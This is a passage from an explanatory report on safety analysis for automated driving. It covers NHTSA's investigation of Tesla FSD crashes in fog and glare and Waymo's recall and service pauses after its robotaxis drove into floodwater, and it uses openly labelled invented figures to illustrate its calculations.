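In March 2026 NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation and began an engineering analysis, the more thorough second stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes the first stage, and a document with the same title and date opens the second. By then the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA was looking at six more incidents. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, though many of their owners may rarely use it.

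According to Land Line, a US trucking magazine, an upgrade to this stage means NHTSA has enough information to suggest the problem may be real and significant. An investigation is not a finding of defect. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency typically finishes the second stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after 13 October, mentions no outcome.

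NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it alleged that FSD did not react appropriately to poor visibility. Since 2026 it has alleged that FSD fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver.

### How degradation detection works

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and at the same time developed a degradation detection system, which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to recognise when the camera images have become unusable and alert the driver. Tesla has not published how it does this. The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, suggest that it is a software classifier, trained on example images, that triggers an alert when its confidence passes a threshold. NHTSA asks how many of the examples show fog, glare or dust, and how often two versions, the Legacy Vision Failsafe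 and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, were right and wrong.

The threshold is hard to choose because poor visibility is rare. As an invented example, suppose poor visibility is present for 0.5% of driving time, and the classifier recognises 90% of it but also raises a false alarm for 1% of the time in good visibility. More than two thirds of the alarm time would then be false. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 0.1% and the recognised share to 70%. Most of the remaining alarms would be justified, but the car would miss three times as much of the poor visibility. NHTSA also asks Tesla how each attempt to reduce false braking and slowdowns changed the number of missed conditions.

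In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Its reasons are not public, and NHTSA has asked for them. False alerts are less annoying without a chime, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen may miss a silent alert.

The alert also has to come early. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 m per second. Suppose the system needs two seconds to recognise fog and half a second to issue the alert, and the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand and brake (these figures are also invented). The car then covers about 150 m before braking begins and another 55 m while stopping at 7 m/s². In fog with a visibility of 100 m, the driver would first see a stationary car at 77 m if it had the same contrast as the pedestrian in the first section. The alert must therefore come while the road ahead still looks empty, so that the driver has time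 to slow down.

### Late alerts and lost vehicles

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers then revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, again with a missing or late alert. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

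Two layers of protection failed together in those cases, since the car detected neither the other vehicle nor the poor visibility. Both layers depend on the same cameras, so this was not entirely a coincidence. The cases also fit Zhu's warning that a condition can be dangerous without being extreme.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded in its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

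That wording is weaker than a claim that the update would have prevented them, and the update would apparently not have changed the other six crashes. Nine cases are also too few for a reliable percentage. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the update could affect would run from 7% to 70%. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

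Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Calculating a hazard rate from the nine crashes requires knowing how many hours FSD was in use in glare, fog or dust. In an example with invented hours and shares, drivers use FSD for 100 million hours, 0.5% of them in these conditions. Nine crashes in those 500,000 hours would be a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the share were 2%, the rate would be a quarter of that. Even the correct crash rate would be lower than the hazard rate in these conditions, because drivers intervene before many hazards end in a crash.

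A reply to NHTSA's letter would supply only part of the missing information. The agency asks for the monthly miles driven with FSD since July 2024, a period that begins after the fatal crash, and does not ask for a breakdown by weather.

### How common is "relatively common"?

In the July letter, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". It had used almost the same words in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), but neither letter gives a frequency. If the description is right, Tesla can't defend a missing alert by arguing that the conditions were too rare to foresee.

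Crash statistics give a rough upper limit on the share of driving time spent in fog. The US Federal Highway Administration has put the number of crashes in fog at roughly 25,000 to 39,000 a year, depending on the period, out of about six million crashes, or 0.4% to 0.65%. If an hour of driving in fog is at least as dangerous as an average hour, fog's share of driving time can't be larger than its share of crashes. That puts it below 1%, which is exposure class E2 in ISO 26262. This is a national average, and drivers in a foggy valley may well be in a higher class.

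For glare, the partly invented calculation in the section on the Japanese framework gave about 0.3% of driving time, which is also E2. But a commuter who drives into a low sun for ten minutes a day on 60 days a year spends ten hours in glare. That is 2.5% of 400 hours of driving a year, which is E3. Airborne dust varies too much by region for a single national class to mean much.

Rated by frequency, fog and a low sun ahead are both probably E3, because an average driver meets each at least once a month. Frequency seems the better basis here, since a detector's inability to recognise glare stays hidden until the car drives into glare.

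Strictly speaking, these classes apply only to faults, and under ISO 21448 the hazard would stay in the analysis anyway. But on these figures, glare and fog are far too frequent to leave out. The section on the highway pilot used an illustrative budget of 10⁻⁸ hazardous behaviours per hour. With that budget, a condition present 0.3% of the time is negligible only if the system behaves hazardously less than once in 300,000 hours of driving in that condition.

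### What a documented assumption would contain

Requests 7 and 8 of the July letter come close to a template for a written worst-case assumption. In request 7, NHTSA asks which conditions FSD tolerates, which it recognises and which it doesn't. In request 8, it asks how far and how accurately the sensors measure. The entries in the table's last column are invented and unrelated to Tesla's system.

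| What NHTSA asks for | Role in a safety analysis | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that may reduce the ability to detect and project a path | Triggering conditions | Fog with visibility below 300 m |
| Conditions the system recognises and keeps driving in | Designed robustness | Fog with visibility down to 150 m |
| Conditions in which it hands over to the driver, with the parameters that decide this | Limit of the ODD | Fog with visibility below 150 m |
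| Time from the first sign of the condition to recognition, alert and disengagement | Time available to the driver | Recognition after 1 s, alert after 1.5 s, disengagement after 10 s |
| Conditions it cannot recognise | Hazards without a warning | Thin dust with the sun behind it |
| Greatest distance for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Effect of each influencing factor on the sensor | Stationary car detected at 80 m in fog with a visibility of 150 m |
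| Accuracy of relative speed in the same conditions | Effect of each influencing factor on the sensor | Within 10 km/h |

The answers must be consistent with each other. By the test robot's stopping formula, a detection distance of 80 m is enough to stop from about 79 km/h. If a system's entry gives that distance for fog with a visibility of 150 m, but the system keeps driving at 110 km/h in such fog, its answers contradict each other, and an outsider could see this from the two numbers alone.

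NHTSA also asks for the severity of each condition in measurable terms, such as visibility range or fog density. The test robot's sheet lacked a lower limit of this kind. Manufacturers may not have such measurements, and the agency accepts comparable test data instead. If Tesla has neither, it has to explain how and why it expects performance to differ from performance in ideal conditions.

The two requests still leave gaps. Request 8 covers fog, smoke and glare but omits dust, though smoke may serve as a substitute. Neither request covers combinations, such as fog with a low sun behind it, or how often each condition occurs. NHTSA also defines reduced visibility as a condition the vehicle can't clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness. But wipers can't clear the rain between the car and a pedestrian, which shortened the cameras' detection range on the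 Virginia Smart Roads.

Tesla's answers to these two requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight other requests, including those on the individual crashes and on false alarms, in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published any answers by mid-October.

Much of what Tesla submits may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists. Tesla made similar requests for data on 22 incidents in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and on eight incidents in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). It argues that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing how its software works, what data the cars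 transmit and how it investigates incidents. Outsiders can't check whether Tesla has a careful internal safety analysis with a limit for each condition.

### The driver as the safeguard

Tesla relies on the driver when the cameras fail. It requires drivers, in its owner's manuals, to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, and it states in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. On this view, a missing alert need not be dangerous, because an attentive driver can see the glare or fog and take over. This probably works most of the time, and crash reports don't include the successful interventions.

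The driver is a weaker safeguard in poor visibility because the same fog or sun can impair both the camera and the driver's eyes. As an example with invented figures, suppose FSD misses a vehicle ahead in one of 100 encounters in glare, and an attentive driver on a clear day fails to correct such a mistake one time in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 encounters. But if the driver fails one time in five with the sun in their eyes, the rate is one in 500, which is 20 times as high.

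A camera's poor view can also be dangerous when the driver sees the road well, because the driver then has no reason to suspect a problem. Electrek, which is very critical of Tesla, writes that moisture can condense between the lens and the outer cover, and that the driver won't know unless they look at the camera images. It gives no figures on how often this happens. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

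The car monitors the driver's face and eyes with a cabin camera. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate in poor lighting or when the driver wears sunglasses. Drivers tend to wear sunglasses when the sun is low, so glare may impair the front cameras, the driver's view and the monitoring of the driver at the same time. The car may still be able to detect hands on the wheel. Digital Trends also describes a driver who said that FSD failed to slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved only at the last moment.

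Tesla's public statements also shape what drivers expect. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 of these statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Taken literally, Musk's statement would mean an ODD with no weather limit, and the worst case within it would be the most extreme conditions physically possible.

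Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Tesla to object to a function that seems to have recommended FSD to drowsy drivers. She warned that the function could encourage drivers to rely too much on the system. Since foreseeable misuse can be a triggering condition, a safety analysis that relies on the driver has to estimate how often drivers look away. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list the kinds of misuse it considered.

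### Better camera processing and the crash statistics

NHTSA reports that, during an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term seems to mean that the neural network receives the camera chip's raw brightness values before the usual processing compresses them into an ordinary image. This would preserve differences in brightness within very bright or very dark areas. However, pixels that have already saturated on the chip contain no such differences, so the method can't remove every kind of overexposure.

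It might also help in fog, if the software can work with less contrast. For the invented pedestrian with a contrast of 0.5, lowering the smallest usable contrast from 0.1 to 0.05 would extend the detection distance from 54 to 77 m at a visibility of 100 m. NHTSA has asked which cars have the function, how Tesla tested it in poor visibility, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

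Musk argued in August 2025 that radar and lidar make driving less safe, because the software can't determine which sensor is right when they disagree with the cameras. Conflicting signals are a problem, but radar is the only sensor that JAMA rates as little affected by both fog and a low sun. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. The agency considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a system that uses only cameras.

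Tesla bases its broader safety argument on crash statistics. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures measure the car and the driver together, and drivers may switch FSD off in bad weather.

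They are also averages over all conditions. If 0.5% of the miles were in poor visibility and the collision rate there were ten times as high (invented figures), the overall rate would rise by only 4.5%. FSD could therefore be safer than manual driving on average and still have a serious problem in fog.

Tesla also plans to operate cars without a driver. Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reports that NHTSA asked how Tesla's planned robotaxis in Austin would react to reduced visibility. With no driver to alert, such a car has to recognise reduced visibility and slow down or stop by itself. In the timing example above, it would save the three seconds that the driver needs, but nobody would be there to brake if it failed to recognise the fog.

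## Waymo's robotaxis and flooded roads

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis in about a dozen US cities with nobody at the wheel to correct a mistake. The cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. In April 2026, one drove into floodwater that its software had detected.

### Two floods in San Antonio

Waymo opened its service in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. In early April, floodwater stranded one of its cars near McCullough Avenue. On 20 April, a second car entered a flooded road, and the current washed it into Salado Creek. Both cars were empty and nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reports that the airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day.

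Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and on 24 April its safety board decided on a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filled in, covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect that the manufacturer must remedy. It did not take the cars off the road. Waymo owns the whole fleet and had applied an interim remedy to it on 20 April.

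### Slowing without stopping

According to the recall report, on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be too deep or too fast-flowing to drive through. On 20 April, the car detected the water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit and "proceeded at reduced speed". NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes a vehicle that may slow and then drive into standing water.

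The car detected the water but responded wrongly, whereas in most of the earlier examples a sensor missed something. The software may have underestimated the chance that the lane was impassable, or it may have estimated it correctly and followed a bad rule. Waymo left the report's cause field blank and did not state how far away the car was when it detected the water. At 40 mph, the test robot's formula gives a stopping distance of 58 m on a dry road, and nearly 100 m if water halves the braking.

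Judging a flood is hard because cameras and lidar measure the water's surface, while the danger depends on its depth and current. A shallow puddle can look much like a deep, flooded dip in the road. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues look for this kind of gap between the quantity a designer cares about and the quantity a sensor measures.

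A simple decision rule shows why a car might slow down and carry on. Let p be the probability that the water is untraversable, E the harm from entering such water, and S the harm from stopping for a harmless puddle. Stopping is the better choice if p · E > (1 − p) · S, which means

p > S / (S + E).

If E is 50 times S, the car should stop once p exceeds 2%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road because a following vehicle may run into the car. If that makes S five times as large, the limit rises to 9%. These ratios are invented. Such a trade-off could explain why the defect concerned faster roads, though Waymo hasn't confirmed it. Slowing down is a sensible compromise when the water is shallow, but when it is deep, the car still drives into it, only later.

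### Rare on average, common in a storm

If flooded roads made up 10⁻⁵ of operating time (an invented figure), a car running ten hours a day would spend about two minutes a year on them. A fleet of 3,791 such cars would spend 3,791 × 10 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.4 hours a day on them, or 138 hours a year. On paper, then, the fleet would encounter flooded roads every day, even though any one car rarely would.

In reality, the fleet would go for weeks without encountering a flood and then encounter many at once. Suppose that all 138 hours fall on 20 storm days, with 200 cars running in the affected city on each day, and that all the flooding is on roads that account for 5% of the driving there. The same 138 hours then give three very different occurrence probabilities.

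| Driving considered | Operating hours | Hours on flooded roads | Occurrence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, whole year | 13.8 million | 138 | 0.001% |
| Affected cities on storm days | 40,000 | 138 | 0.35% |
| Flood-prone roads on storm days | 2,000 | 138 | 6.9% |

The average in the first row is correct for calculating the fleet's total hazard rate, but it is misleading for deciding whether a car should go out in San Antonio this afternoon, because the probability on the relevant roads is almost 7,000 times as high. Even this average is too high to justify leaving floods out of the analysis. If a car drove into deep water once in ten hours on flooded roads, floods would add 10⁻⁶ hazardous behaviours per operating hour, a hundred times the illustrative budget in the section on the highway pilot.

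The known incidents are similarly concentrated. San Antonio had "a few dozen" Waymo cars in September, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). If it had 40 in April, about 1% of the fleet accounted for both of that month's publicly known strandings, a rate per car about 100 times the fleet average. Two events are a small sample, and choosing the city after seeing where the incidents happened exaggerates the contrast, but central Texas is known for its flash floods.

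Rain comes in bursts. On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches, compared with an average of 2.6 for the whole month, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). At least five Waymo cars got stuck in the city that day. With the invented rates above, the fleet would have about 14 cars a year in deep water, or one every 26 days, and a planner who relied on that average might think one recovery crew was enough. But five cars stuck at once need more help, and flooded streets also slow the crews.

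### A worst case that follows the weather

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to add restrictions at times and places where its cars were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur".

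This amounts to a worst-case assumption that the operator switches on and off. When the weather in an area passes some limit, the operator treats the risky roads there as flooded and impassable, and keeps the cars away. The defect then matters less, because the car no longer has to assess the water. The same roads stay open in dry weather, so this approach is far less conservative than a fixed ODD that excluded them all year.

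By the rough estimates in the table above, stopping all cars in the affected cities on the 20 storm days would lose 40,000 operating hours. That is only 0.3% of the year's total, but it is 290 hours for every hour on a flooded road that it prevents. Closing only the flood-prone roads would lose 2,000 hours, or 14 for each hour prevented. Both figures assume that the operator knows the days and the roads in advance. If only one storm warning in three led to floods, the lost hours would triple. Closing a few roads can also block trips that merely cross them.

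Waymo hasn't published which roads its restrictions apply to, or the rain intensity, forecast or warning level at which they begin. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much flooding the restrictions cover.

### Atlanta, before the warning

The restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May, a month after Waymo introduced them. Waymo said that one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). It said the storm was unpredicted and fast, and that the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued an advisory. Waymo calls these alerts only one of its inputs, but the others evidently didn't keep the cars away in time either.

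One passenger, who works for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times on one ride. The car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park. It then drove onto a flooded road, at normal speed by her account, and stood there for five to ten minutes. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through. Remote staff had to reverse the car out of the water twice.

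If the passenger's account is right, the second stop differs from the defect in the recall, because the car apparently didn't slow down and may not have detected the water at all. The first stop raises a different problem for a safety analysis. A driverless car is supposed to pull over when conditions become too difficult, but the assumption that a safe place to stop is nearby can fail in the same storm, because low-lying car parks flood too.

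The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main, and Waymo didn't answer. Controls based on weather wouldn't help in that case, however good the forecasts, so the car itself would have to recognise and avoid the water.

### San Francisco, in the water and ahead of it

Waymo had more warning in San Francisco, where it had monitored the storm of 18 November for hours and reduced its fleet before it suspended the service at about 11 a.m. At least five of the remaining cars still got stuck. One passenger waited half an hour while remote operators tried to move her car. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a car standing in a flooded crosswalk, with traffic driving around it, and another that stood in the road and told its rider to stay inside.

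It isn't clear whether the water disabled these cars or whether they stopped because they detected it. If they stopped because they detected it, the error was roughly the opposite of the one in San Antonio. Lowering the limit on p in the decision rule makes a car stop more often, including in front of puddles that other drivers cross. Stopping is safer for the car than ending up in a creek, but a stopped car can block an ambulance.

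Waymo acted earlier before the next storm, pausing its whole Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) gives Waymo's reasons as severe storm forecasts, public safety advisories and "historic King Tides", the highest tides of the year. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, which relays the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting, adds that the latest forecast was already milder than the mayor's first warning. The tides could still flood low-lying streets with little or no rain, so a restriction based on rain intensity alone would not have covered this risk.

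### What the pauses cost

The length of the pauses varied enormously.

| Place | Passenger service suspended in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | 20 April to about 17 September | Almost five months |
| Atlanta | 20 to 27 May | About a week |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 18 November, 11 a.m., to the next morning | Less than a day |
| San Francisco Bay Area | From 23 November, 4 a.m. | No end date when announced |

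Waymo's suspension of robotaxi service after floodwater incidents reached six cities at its widest, in May (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*). That month Waymo also stopped all freeway rides while it worked on software for construction zones and flooded roads (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). Service resumed in San Antonio in September (Karlis, 2026, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*) and has also resumed in Atlanta (CBS News, *Waymos back on Atlanta roads after severe weather led to suspended service*).

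San Antonio's was the most expensive pause per car. Forty cars running ten hours a day for 150 days add up to 60,000 hours, more than the invented fleet would lose by stopping on all 20 storm days of the year. Most of those 150 days were presumably dry. A pause that ends with the storm is cheap by comparison, while one that lasts until the operator trusts its software again can cost far more than the weather does. (Waymo did use part of the time to drive there without customers.)

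The benefit of the restrictions is harder to measure, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many cars they have kept out of deep water. None of the reports on these floods mentions an injury, but someone could have died if the car in Salado Creek had been occupied. The benefit to riders also depends on what they do when they can't take a robotaxi. The stranded passenger in Atlanta finished her journey with a human driver in the same storm, so she still faced the risk in another car. Riders avoid that risk if they stay home, as San Francisco's mayor had urged anyone without an essential trip to do.

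Suspending the service for a day or two of severe weather seems clearly worth it. The case for suspending it across a city for months is weaker, unless the operator can't tell which afternoons will be dangerous. The incident in Atlanta suggests that Waymo sometimes couldn't tell in May.

### What the recall reveals about the earlier analysis

Waymo's account of the problem is fairly narrow. In the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), a spokesperson identified "an area of improvement" related to flooded lanes on higher-speed roads and said the company provides over half a million trips a week in demanding environments.

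Waymo had clearly considered floods before April. Its software could classify water as potentially untraversable, so somebody had treated it as a triggering condition. The company also had weather limits. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports a pause in December 2025, which Waymo told customers was due to a flash flood warning. Waymo was able to tighten its restrictions on the day of the accident, so it probably already had the tools to enforce them and only changed the limits.

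The public documents don't show what depth of water Waymo assumed, how often it expected floods, or whether it had tested the decision to slow down. The accident doesn't prove that the estimate was careless, because accepting any residual risk means accepting that accidents will sometimes happen.

The final remedy might have addressed some of this. In May NHTSA required Waymo to describe it in an amended report, but no such report for the flooding recall appears to be public as of late November. By September Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, as CultureMap San Antonio reports, and had made its alerts react faster to heavy rain. The stranded cars in San Francisco two months later suggest these changes didn't solve the whole problem.

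The chronology in the recall report starts on 20 April and omits the stranding two weeks earlier, so it is unknown whether that car failed in the same way and whether Waymo changed anything afterwards. Two events in a fortnight do not prove that the company had underestimated the risk. If it had expected one a year across the fleet, and events were independent, the chance of two in a given fortnight would be about one in 1,400. But floods cluster, and both cars were in the same city in the same rainy month, so the true chance was much higher.
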